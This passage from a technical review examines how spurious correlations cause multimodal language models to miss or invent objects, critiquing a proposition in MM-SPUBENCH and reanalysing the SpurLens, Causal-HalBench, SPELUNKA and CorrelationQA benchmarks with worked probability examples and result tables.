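and divides both sides by p(z). This turns the left side into the first result and the right side into the second, which gives the proposition. With the correct denominator, the left side would be divided by p(z | c) instead. For a strong spurious correlation that is a much larger number, and it can cancel the whole difference.

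### A counterexample with 10,000 photographs

A hypothetical collection has 10,000 captioned photographs, of which 1,000 show a bathroom. It includes 1,000 soap dispensers, 600 of them in bathrooms. The image feature x is a glossy surface, which appears in 45 per cent of bathroom photographs and 20 per cent of the others, regardless of which object they show. The text feature y is a caption that names the dispenser. People write such captions for 20 per cent of the dispensers in bathrooms and 70 per cent of those elsewhere, and never for other objects.

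| Photographs | In a bathroom | Elsewhere | Share in a bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.10 |
| Soap dispenser (c) | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Glossy surface (x) | 450 | 1,800 | 0.20 |
| Glossy surface and dispenser (x, c) | 270 | 80 | 0.77 |
| Caption names dispenser (y) | 120 | 280 | 0.30 |
| Glossy surface and such a caption (x, y) | 54 | 56 | 0.49 |

Both premises hold. For images, the share of bathrooms rises from 0.20 to 0.77 when we add the answer. For text it stays at 0.30, because every photograph with such a caption already shows a dispenser. But for the same reason the share in the last row also stays the same, at 0.49, so the conclusion is false. The appendix's final expression for the left side gives 0.77 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 2.3, which can't be a probability. Restoring p(z | c) to the denominator gives 0.39, which is still wrong, because x and y are not in general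 independent among dispensers.

A correct relation is easier to write with odds, p / (1 − p). If x and y are independent once we know whether z is present, each multiplies the odds of z by its own factor, so

odds(z | x, y) = odds(z | x) × odds(z | y) / odds(z)

If the same independence holds among pictures with answer c, the formula also holds with c added to every condition. Dividing one by the other gives

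odds(z | x, y, c) / odds(z | x, y) = [odds(z | x, c) / odds(z | x)] × [odds(z | y, c) / odds(z | y)] × [odds(z) / odds(z | c)]

In the example, the three brackets are 13.5, 1 and 1/13.5, and their product is 1. The third bracket is needed because p(z | x, c) and p(z | y, c) both include the general link between bathrooms and dispensers, so multiplying them counts it twice. If the text premise holds exactly, the conclusion holds only when the glossy surface makes the link between bathroom and answer much stronger than it is in the collection as a whole.

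That can happen if, for example, only 100 of the 1,000 dispensers are in bathrooms, the same one in ten as for all photographs. Suppose a different image feature appears on 81 of these bathroom dispensers, on 24 of the dispensers elsewhere, and on 300 other objects, none of them in a bathroom. The caption feature is now a mention of tiles, which occurs in 54 per cent of bathroom photographs and 14 per cent of the rest, whatever the object. The numbers in the premises are still 0.20 and 0.77 for images and 0.30 and 0.30 for text. But the third bracket is now 1, so the odds rise by the full factor of 13.5, and the share of bathrooms goes from 0.49 to 0.93. The premises therefore do not determine whether the conclusion holds, since it is true in this collection and false in the other. However, dispensers in this collection are no more common in bathrooms than anywhere else, so it is not an example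 of what people usually mean by a spurious correlation.

The proposition would still fail if the core feature were the dispenser's outline instead of a glossy surface, which arguably isn't a proper core feature because it depends on the room and not on the object. The numbers in the table's last row would change, but all the photographs in it would still show dispensers, because the captions name them, and conditioning on the answer would still remove none of them. Whenever the text names the object, the text premise is true and the conclusion is false, whatever the image contains.

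The text premise could also be true if text carried no association between bathrooms and dispensers, but that seems unlikely for a language model trained on descriptions of the world. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) finds that the image vectors inside a language model overlap heavily with the main directions in which text vectors vary. Removing those directions from the image vectors cut hallucinations of objects that often appear with a dining table by more than half on average. The paper attributes these hallucinations to associations the language model learned from text. However, some of the association may have come from the encoder, since the same directions in the image vectors could carry associations from both sources.

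### When the object is plain to see

The image premise has a difficulty of its own. Bathroom pictures of dispensers are a subset of bathroom pictures, so p(z | x) is at least p(c | x) × p(z | x, c), and therefore

p(z | x, c) / p(z | x) ≤ 1 / p(c | x)

If the core features make the answer 50 per cent likely, conditioning on the answer as well can at most double the probability of the cue. At 95 per cent, it can raise that probability by at most about a twentieth, and at 100 per cent it can't raise it at all. The same limit applies to the conclusion, with x and y together in place of x. So the inequality can be strong only when the core features leave the answer very uncertain.

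Yet researchers usually study spurious correlations in tasks where the core features fully determine the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this one of the most canonical cases. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird's body determines the label. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds among the datasets with a spurious correlation, but it has none if the inequality is taken literally.

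Models learn a spurious cue even when another feature always gives the correct label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always gave the correct label, one was a cue that agreed with the label about 90 per cent of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

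The reason lies in which classifier training produces when several fit the data. Puli and colleagues made the cue's values ten times as large as the reliable feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the cue had the same effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature. When a straight boundary can separate the data, standard training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights for a given safety margin. That solution used the cue for most examples and used the noise to fit the hundred or so exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few enough and the cue's values large enough, even with fewer features than examples.

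A linear classifier is very different from an image encoder, but the experiment shows that a model can depend heavily on a cue even when the image premise is false. Conversely, Sagawa and colleagues made a network rely less on backgrounds without changing the correlation in its training images. Whether the premise is true is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder has a bias to pass on.

### From a property of the data to a property of the model

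The quantities in Definition 3.1 all describe the training pairs, not the encoder's vectors, the connector, or the model's answer about the boot. Two MLLMs trained on the same pairs would therefore satisfy the definition equally, even if one called the boot a boot and the other called it a soap dispenser.

A later definition with the same first author does refer to a trained model, though to CLIP and not to an MLLM. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, take the vectors v and u that CLIP computes for an image and a text, and add a vector s for a cue that the text leaves out, such as the land behind a landbird. By their definition, CLIP has a multimodal spurious bias if

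p(v | u) ≈ p(v | u, s) and p(u | v) ≈ p(u | v, s)

The definition is meant to capture the idea that "a photo of a landbird" already implies land to the model, so mentioning the land changes nothing. But mentioning that the photo was taken on a Tuesday would also change nothing, because the day is irrelevant, and the definition doesn't distinguish the two cases. Ye and colleagues then try to prove that a model with this bias will favour the wrong class, but their proof assumes that the probability of the right class is close to zero, which is most of what they needed to prove.

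The bias the paper tries to define does exist. In the paper's tests, a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 encoder classified 88.6 per cent of Waterbirds images correctly on average, but only 27.6 per cent in the worst group.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, define the effect of a cue on an MLLM through its answers. They criticise *MM-SPUBENCH* for detecting bias without a rigorous causal analysis, and propose

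effect = E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

Here Y is the model's answer, Q the question and X the original image. The image x′ is a copy in which an image generator has replaced one object with another that seldom appears in such a scene. "Do" marks a deliberate change, and E is the average. For example, Xu and colleagues replace a skier with a bear and ask whether there are skis in the picture. If the model answers yes for the original and no for the copy, where the skis are still present, it was probably relying on the skier. The generator may also have damaged the skis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to limit it by discarding poor images by hand.

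This definition would distinguish the two MLLMs that disagree about the boot. But it applies to the model as a whole, so a large effect could come from the encoder, the language model's priors about skis, or both.

### What remains of the argument

One version of the claim is true without a proposition, because if the encoder gives two photographs exactly the same vectors, the language model receives the same input for both and can't tell them apart. An encoder that discarded the boot's shape and kept only the bathroom would therefore always pass its error on. Real encoders rarely lose that much. Their vectors usually contain traces of both the boot and the bathroom, and the model's answer depends on which of them the later parts of the model use.

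The bias could plausibly spread in that case too. When developers train the connector to reproduce captions, it must learn to predict the words "soap dispenser" from the encoder's vectors. If the bathroom is the most prominent thing in those vectors, and most dispensers in the captioned images are in bathrooms, the connector can reduce its errors by mapping "bathroom" to something that the language model treats as "soap dispenser". Training could equally well keep the bias from spreading, because the language model receives hundreds of patch vectors, including those at the boot's position, and may learn from varied questions to rely on them.

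*MM-SPUBENCH* cites smaller models' poor scores on its questions as support for the proposition, but those scores don't distinguish between the two possibilities. The smaller and larger versions of LLaVA-1.5 use the same encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain why the smaller one did worse. The abstract of the revised version no longer mentions a cascade from the vision model into the alignment. It mentions only data patterns at inference time that can bring out spurious biases.

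The hypothesis that bias spreads from the encoder to the model's answers is therefore reasonable but unproven. Testing it requires examining the parts separately, for instance by training classifiers directly on the encoder's features, as in *Seeing What's Not There* (2025), or by changing the encoder while keeping the language model and the training data the same.

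## Missed and invented objects: comparing images with and without a cue

Any reliance on spurious cues should show in an MLLM's answers, whichever part of the model is responsible. In *Seeing What's Not There*, Hosseini and colleagues introduced SpurLens, a method for measuring how often models miss or invent objects in ordinary photographs.

### How SpurLens chooses a cue

SpurLens handles one class of object at a time. For fire hydrants, the steps are:

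1. GPT-4 suggests 32 objects and background elements that often appear in pictures of hydrants.
2. Further questions to GPT-4 filter the suggestions. A cue must be able to exist without a hydrant, must not be part of one, and must not accompany almost every hydrant. It must also have a definite place in the picture, which rules out "sunlight".
3. OWLv2, a detector that can look for any object named in words, scores every photograph for each remaining cue. SpurLens sorts the photographs by this score, and people check the detector's results by eye.
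4. The MLLM answers three yes/no questions, all asking in different words whether there is a hydrant, about the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest.
5. SpurLens calculates the difference between the two sets for every cue and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

For all five models tested, SpurLens kept a storm drain as the cue for recognising hydrants in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

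Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and the hallucination rate (HR) is the share of "yes" answers when it is absent. With s for images that contain the cue and c for images that don't,

PA_s = P(yes | object present, cue present), PA_c = P(yes | object present, cue absent)

HR_s = P(yes | object absent, cue present), HR_c = P(yes | object absent, cue absent)

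The Spurious Gap is PA_s − PA_c for recognition and HR_s − HR_c for hallucination. Hosseini and colleagues average over a dataset's classes to get results for the whole dataset.

Overall accuracy can hide a large gap. If α is the share of hydrant photographs without the cue, then PA = (1 − α)PA_s + αPA_c, and therefore

PA_s − PA = α(PA_s − PA_c)

Hosseini and colleagues call the Spurious Gap a relaxation of the definition in *MM-SPUBENCH*, which they restate in terms of the model's answers as PA_s ≫ PA, where PA_s is accuracy on images with the cue and PA is overall accuracy. The difference PA_s − PA equals the Spurious Gap times α, the share of images without the cue, so it is small when the cue is nearly always present, even if the gap is large. Suppose 95 per cent of hydrant photographs show a street, and the model recognises 96 per cent of the hydrants in those photographs but only 76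 per cent of the rest. The Spurious Gap is 20 points, but overall accuracy is 95 per cent, one point below PA_s.

The hallucination rate follows a similar formula, HR = (1 − β)HR_c + βHR_s, where β is the share of object-free images that contain the cue, and HR_s and HR_c are the rates with and without it. Hosseini and colleagues treat HR_c as roughly zero and conclude that HR_s ≈ HR/β, but this works only if HR_c is much smaller than βHR_s. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, they measured an HR_s of 11.2 per cent and an HR_c of 1.4 per cent. If one object-free image in a hundred contained the cue, HR would be 1.5 per cent and HR/β would be 150 per cent, far above the measured HR_s.

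### How often the models were wrong

The main tests cover four open models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.6) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They use photographs from 79 of the COCO classes, 100 ImageNet classes, and HardImageNet, which has 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. K is 100 for COCO and 50 for the other two. The table gives perception accuracy, in per cent, with and without the cue.

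| Model | HardImageNet | ImageNet subset | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 / 88.2 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 |

For hallucination, the software needs photographs that lack the object. On COCO it searches images of the same broad category, such as other vehicles when the object is a bus. On the ImageNet subset it searches 5,000 random images from other classes. These are the hallucination rates with and without the cue:

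| Model | ImageNet subset | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are as published, but Hosseini and colleagues probably swapped its COCO and ImageNet results in both tables. The class-by-class gaps they report for this model average about 14 points for recognition and 16 for hallucination on COCO, and about 10 and 6 on the ImageNet subset. They also write that hallucination on the ImageNet subset is at least 18 times as frequent with the cue, which is true of Qwen3.5-9B only if its two sets of results are switched back. If they are, its accuracy on COCO falls from 97.0 per cent with the cue to 83.3 per cent without it, a somewhat larger drop than the published one.

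The averages combine classes with very different gaps. GPT-4o-mini's recognition gap on COCO is 1.3 points for giraffes, 21.3 for hydrants and 67.2 for keyboards, where the cue is a wrist rest. A newer model, from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, also had a gap of 22.7 points on HardImageNet for gymnastic horizontal bars, where the cue is a foam pit.

The errors also occur when the prompt doesn't ask about a particular object. When asked to describe COCO photographs in detail, Qwen2-VL mentioned the absent object in 8.8 per cent of its descriptions when the cue was present and 1.4 per cent when it was not.

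### Why the largest gap is too large

SpurLens reports the largest of many gaps, and this selection inflates the result, as it did for CounterAnimal. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the objects, no cue affects it, and it gives the same answer to all three wordings of the question. The gap between two random sets of 50 photographs then has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the largest of 16 such gaps will average nearly 11 points.

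Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect by putting the photographs of each class in random order 16 times and keeping the largest gap. They repeated this procedure 16 times and averaged the results. The table compares these random gaps with the SpurLens gaps. Its last column shows the gaps from HardImageNet's own ranking of the photographs by spurious cues. Each class has only one such ranking, so there was no largest gap to select.

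| Model | COCO, SpurLens | COCO, random | HardImageNet, SpurLens | HardImageNet, random | HardImageNet, existing ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |

More than half of each model's gap on COCO could arise by chance, as could nearly all of Qwen2-VL's gap on HardImageNet. Subtracting the random gap from the SpurLens gap gives only a rough correction, because filtering may leave more or fewer than 16 cues, and some of them, such as a tree and a branch, select much the same photographs.

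The existing ranking is better evidence that the bias is real. Without selection, chance gaps would tend to cancel out over 15 classes, but the gaps under this ranking average between 5.8 and 12.1 points. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half could also keep selection from inflating the SpurLens results.

Hosseini and colleagues report no random comparison for hallucination, but they did run a simpler test that doesn't involve selecting the largest gap. They used Spurious ImageNet, an existing dataset with 75 images per class that contain a known cue but not the object. Qwen2-VL reported the object in 9.5 per cent of these images and in 1.1 per cent of random ImageNet images. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 3.2 and 0.3 per cent. The absolute gaps are smaller than the ones found with SpurLens, but both models still invented objects about nine or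 more times as often when the cue was present.

The gaps can't be used to rank models, as Hosseini and colleagues say. Each model has its own set of cues and is therefore tested on its own photographs. Chance also inflates the gaps of some models more than others, because a model that is almost always right, like Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, has less room for large random differences.

### Is the cue responsible?

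Two checks by human annotators support the sorting of the photographs. In the first, annotators looked for the cue in the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring photographs of 45 classes. They agreed with the detector on 84 to 89 per cent of the high-scoring photographs and about 95 per cent of the low-scoring ones. In the second, they labelled the cue for 20 random pairs of object and cue in COCO, and the gaps calculated from their labels correlated at 0.988 with those from SpurLens. The choice of GPT-4 to suggest cues doesn't seem to matter much. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B suggested cues instead, 42 to 52 per cent of their suggestions were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's.

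But these checks only establish that the cue is in the pictures where SpurLens detects it. Pictures with and without the cue can also differ in other ways. A photograph that shows a storm drain was probably taken close to the kerb, so a hydrant in it may be larger and clearer than one in a picture of a whole street.

Some of the cues are also doubtful. For carrots, SpurLens selected "vegetable" as the cue for all five models, with recognition gaps of 25 to 34 points. A carrot is a vegetable, so the detector may have given high scores to pictures in which the carrots were easy to see. The same may have happened with pacifiers in the ImageNet subset, where the cue is "teething toy" and four of the five gaps are above 65 points.

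The hallucination tests have a similar problem. Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.6 reported an unlabelled sandwich about 67 percentage points more often in images with mustard than in images without it. But a COCO food photograph with mustard and no labelled sandwich may well show a hot dog, which some people would call a sandwich. Hosseini and colleagues did remove keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from these tests because COCO's labels often missed them.

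### Waterbirds and CelebA

The backgrounds in Waterbirds are artificial, so a bird's size and pose depend much less on the background than a hydrant's appearance does in COCO. Hosseini and colleagues gave three open models a list of the species that count as waterbirds and asked whether the image showed one of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
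|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 96.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 39.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 99.8 | 77.4 |

All three models did 13 to 46 points worse when the background did not match the bird. LLaVA also tended to answer "no" whatever the picture showed, which lowered its accuracy on waterbirds and raised it on landbirds.

Hosseini and colleagues see the gaps as a clear sign of spurious correlations, but hesitate to draw conclusions about everyday use, partly because these models were not trained on the skewed images. They also point out that the pasted birds look unlike the photographs MLLMs learned from, which alone could cause errors. But the birds are pasted onto both backgrounds, so their artificial look doesn't easily explain why accuracy is so much lower on one. A better reason for caution is that the question uses the word "waterbird", which may lead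 a model to look for water despite the list of species.

Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether the people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, had blond hair. It was right for 96.6 per cent of blond men and 98.3 per cent of blond women. Ordinary classifiers trained on CelebA often get fewer than half of the blond men right, a failure that has almost disappeared in Qwen2-VL. Among people without blond hair, accuracy was 81.7 per cent for men and 74.8 per cent for women. The model may call women blond somewhat too often, but Hosseini and colleagues give the difference little weight because many of the labels are doubtful. In their examples where the model and the label disagree, the hair colour is often unclear even to people.

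### Editing the photograph

Xu and colleagues edit photographs to test more directly whether a cue causes an error. In one photograph, for example, they replaced a skier with a bear. Their benchmark, Causal-HalBench, has 757 COCO photographs and 1,387 edited copies. For each edit, the software pairs the object to be replaced with a second object that often appears with it, in this case the skis. Google's Gemini then picks a replacement from the kinds of object that appear least often with skis, and describes the new scene for the image generator.

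Each edited copy comes with three kinds of question, and each kind has its own measure:

- Are there skis? They are in both versions. Contextual accuracy change (CAC) = accuracy on originals − accuracy on copies.
- Is there a snowboard? It is in neither version, but snowboards often appear with people. Absent-object accuracy change (AAC) = accuracy on copies − accuracy on originals.
- Is there a bear? It is only in the copy. Counterfactual hallucination rate (CHR) = 1 − accuracy on copies.

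The third name, CHR, is misleading because the metric is a miss rate. The bear is in the picture, so a model that answers "no" has missed an object rather than invented one.

Xu and colleagues tested seven open MLLMs and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first column shows the share of contextual objects, such as the skis, that each model missed in the original photographs. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

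| Model | Missed in originals | CAC | AAC | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
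| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

Every model found fewer of the unchanged objects after the edit, but the drops are only 1.8 to 8.1 points, whereas the SpurLens gaps on COCO are mostly between 10 and 20 points. The two sets of results come from different models, and Xu and colleagues remove only one cue at a time, which leaves others in place, such as the snowy slope the bear stands on. Even so, the small drops fit the suspicion that chance and differences between photographs account for part of the SpurLens gaps.

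Damage from the editing could also explain part of the drops in accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked the repainted area with CLIP and found that it had become more similar to the new object's name and less similar to the old one's. But the question about skis depends on the area around the bear, which this check doesn't cover. A useful control would have the generator replace the skier with another skier, because any drop in accuracy would then come from the editing.

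The results for absent objects vary more between models. Kimi-VL was right about them 75.2 per cent of the time in the originals and 85.4 per cent in the copies, which suggests that people in the picture had led it to report things that often accompany people. For five of the nine models, accuracy changed by 1.1 points or less, so their answers show little sign of this error.

CHR alone is weak evidence of spurious correlations. Six of the nine models missed the inserted, out-of-place objects less often than they missed the contextual objects in the unedited photographs. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3 per cent of the inserted objects but also 30.0 per cent of the contextual ones, so it seems to answer "no" often, whatever the scene. The inserted objects may also be larger, and so easier to find. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception, missing 29.3 per cent of the inserted objects and 11.1 per cent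 of the contextual ones.

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, and name Qwen2.5-VL as an example. The example depends on the model's high CHR. On CAC, which compares the same objects before and after the edit, Qwen2.5-VL has the smallest drop of the nine models.

The open models also wrote a brief description of each image. In all seven cases, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 7 to 11 percentage points higher for the edited copies than for the whole collection. On the yes/no questions, by contrast, the models made fewer mistakes about absent objects after the edit. Those questions cover only things that usually accompany the replaced object, whereas in a free description a model can name anything, including odd shapes the generator left behind.

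*ReactBench* (2026) includes edits that remove an object without replacing it, and tests models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its examples illustrate several ways a model can be led to report the removed object. A visible object may suggest its usual counterpart, an activity may suggest the person or thing that normally takes part in it, or the scene alone may suggest the object. In another example, the edit changed an object's appearance instead. The model described the change correctly in its reasoning, then explained it away in favour of the usual appearance.

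### Searching without a fixed task

SpurLens and Causal-HalBench both need questions with a right answer. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations where there may be no right answer, such as which faces a model returns for the query "good". It covers models that rank images by how well they match a text: three CLIP models, one SigLIP model and one AIMv2 model (another type of image encoder). It doesn't test MLLMs that answer in text, although these often contain encoders from the same families.

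The method starts from a collection of images of one kind, such as faces. A captioning model describes each image, and a language model extracts the things and attributes that the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "tie". The model under test then ranks all the images for a query. For each attribute e, the score is

Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

If 40 per cent of all faces are smiling but 65 per cent of the top-ranked ones are, the score for "smiling" is 25 points. To filter out chance differences, Parent and colleagues randomly resample the data 1,000 times and keep only the attributes whose 95 per cent interval doesn't include zero.

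The captions will contain errors. If the captioning model mentions a smile for a share t of the smiling faces and a share f of the others, the expected score is (t − f) times the true one. With t = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the 25 points would shrink to 15 but keep their sign. Parent and colleagues therefore conclude that a biased captioning model still gives the right direction as long as t is greater than f. However, their proof assumes that t and f are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. If the captioning model has learned associations similar to those of the model under test, it may mention smiles more readily in the images that the tested model ranks highly. The score could then be positive even if smiles are no more common in those images than in the rest.

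The query "person" is a good test on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, because every image is an equally correct result. The AIMv2 model favoured Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. Parent and colleagues also tested a second collection of faces, UTKFace. Of 15 combinations of model and attribute that had stood out in FairFace and also occurred in UTKFace, 14 had the same sign in both, so the associations are unlikely to be peculiar to one set of photographs. Their size is less certain, because Parent and colleagues derive a margin of error for the score of 15 points at 95 per cent confidence, with 100 top-ranked images out of 2,000. Only two of the 15 shifts in FairFace exceed this margin, though it is a cautious one.

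In another test, they turned half of a set of television photographs grey and used a CLIP model to search for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 results were grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million. The method correctly identified "black-and-white" as the most strongly affected attribute.

Parent and colleagues' Waterbirds test is weaker evidence. Their method extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the captions, and they conclude that it recovered the known correlation. But nearly every Waterbirds image shows water or trees, so any competent captioning model would mention them. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that water is more common among the top-ranked images for "waterbird" than among waterbirds in general.

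Parent and colleagues also measured how well the attributes predict which images a CLIP model will rank in its top 5 per cent, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). With 16 attributes it averaged 0.93 over six queries, better than four methods adapted from earlier work. For jewellery it was 0.93 with 16 attributes but only 0.56 with two. A high value means that the attributes are closely related to the query, not that they are spurious. "Ring" or "bracelet" could help predict the top results for "jewellery" simply because rings and bracelets are jewellery.

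## Question sets built from models' mistakes

SpurLens and Causal-HalBench start from a suspected cue and test whether it changes a model's answers. Researchers can also collect images or questions that a model gets wrong, then look for the cues behind the errors. This can uncover cues that nobody suspected, and the questions needn't be about whether an object is present. But selecting questions this way lowers the scores, because a model will do badly on its own mistakes whatever caused them, and similar models probably will too.

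### Pictures of wrong answers

CorrelationQA, an early question set, used invented mistakes instead of recorded ones. In *The Instinctive Bias*, Han, Lian and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write general-knowledge questions, each with one correct answer and five wrong ones, and had an image generator draw each answer. One question describes a striped African animal related to horses and donkeys. The correct answer is a zebra, and the wrong answers are a tiger, a giraffe, a leopard, a hyena and an elephant. The model receives the question with one of the pictures, such as the tiger, and must reply in at most five words.

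The paper gives a total of 1,218 questions and 7,308 pictures, although the counts for its 13 categories add up to 1,308 questions. For a second version of the test, Han and colleagues replaced each drawing with the answer printed on a white background. Their main measure is

accuracy drop = accuracy with pictures of the right answer − accuracy with pictures of wrong answers

The table gives the results for nine models of the time, in per cent and percentage points.

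| Model | Accuracy with wrong drawings | Drop, drawings | Drop, printed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19 | 18 | 44 |
| CogVLM | 36 | 19 | 46 |
| Qwen-VL | 36 | 29 | 75 |
| Idefics | 41 | 18 | 56 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 44 | 24 | 73 |
| InstructBLIP | 48 | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4V | 57 | 32 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 2 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62 | 5 | 14 |

GPT-4V did worst on questions about colours, which it answered correctly about 89 per cent of the time when given the right picture and 15 per cent when given a wrong one.

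A picture of the right answer reveals the answer, so the drop in accuracy could reflect help from the right picture as well as harm from the wrong ones. To check this, Han and colleagues tested four models on the questions without any picture. Accuracy was about the same as with the right picture, and wrong pictures lowered it more than random pictures from another category did. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the harm done by wrong pictures. GPT-4 answered almost every question in a text-only sample correctly, but it had also written the questions and the answer key.

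The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 seems to have largely ignored the pictures, since it scored only about 63 per cent even when the picture showed the answer. LLaVA-1.5's small drops may therefore not be a sign of robustness, though Han and colleagues credit them to its training on questions that require outside knowledge. Ignoring the pictures would be a serious fault in any task where the answer is in the image.

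CorrelationQA provides little evidence about biases in image encoders, because a model must recognise what a picture shows, such as a tiger, to be misled by it. Drawings of wrong answers did the most damage in categories such as animals, plants and colours. They did the least in history and technology, where answers such as the Industrial Revolution are hard for an image generator to draw. The errors come from models giving the picture too much weight relative to the question. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since people who attach a picture to a question usually mean it to be relevant.

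### Images that CLIP gets wrong

The questions in *MM-SPUBENCH* start from an image encoder's errors. The first version, from 2024, used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the same encoder as in LLaVA-1.5. The encoder classified images from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and from several harder variants of ImageNet, which include sketches, artworks and distorted photographs.

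An image qualified if the right class was missing from the encoder's top few guesses but still ranked above a set cutoff. For the ObjectNet images in the final questions, the right class had to rank from sixth to tenth. For the ImageNet variants, it had to rank from fourth to fortieth. The cutoffs at tenth and fortieth are meant to exclude images with a wrong label or too little to see.

GPT-4 then listed up to five core attributes of the object, based on the right label, and up to five spurious attributes, based on the encoder's wrong guesses. GPT-4V assigned each image one or two of nine cue types and wrote a question with four options, only one correct. Removing questions that conflicted with human knowledge left 2,400 in the set.

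In one question's image, a person holds a black boot over a sink, with a large bottle of mouthwash to the left. The question asks which item someone is holding upright on the flat surface beside the hygiene products, and the options are a container for liquids, a small piece of furniture, a personal hygiene accessory and a footwear object. A model chose the container, and the paper attributes this to a spurious link between "boot" and "container". But the mouthwash bottle is a container for liquids and is beside the sink, so a model could recognise the boot and still answer about the bottle. GPT-4V had instructions not to name the object in the question, so the benchmark also tests whether a model can work out which object the question refers to.

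The diagnosis of the errors is also doubtful. The instructions required GPT-4V to assign every image a type of spurious correlation from the list, with no option for "none of these". But CLIP may misclassify a sketch simply because sketches are hard to recognise. There are also no matching images without the cue, so a model's accuracy mainly measures how well it handles images that are difficult for CLIP.

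### The nine types of cue and the 2024 scores

The table lists the nine types, with an example of each and the accuracy of three models in per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Type of cue | Example of an error | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Missing an animal in a city | 83.6 | 80.4 | 52.7 |
| Texture and noise | Misjudging a fruit with an altered surface | 82.4 | 76.1 | 50.6 |
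| Co-occurring objects | Calling any scene with a microwave a kitchen | 85.3 | 83.7 | 54.6 |
| Relative size | Taking a toy car in close-up for a real car | 67.6 | 64.8 | 35.8 |
| Colour | Missing a green or brown banana | 72.7 | 66.7 | 46.8 |
| Orientation | Missing a face that is not upright | 81.4 | 82.9 | 42.9 |
| Lighting and shadows | Misjudging an object in different light | 84.9 | 83.0 | 60.4 |
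| Perspective and angle | Missing a car seen from above | 70.4 | 70.4 | 37.0 |
| Shape | Taking a deformed fruit for another kind | 73.4 | 67.8 | 42.5 |
| All questions | | 80.9 | 77.2 | 50.1 |

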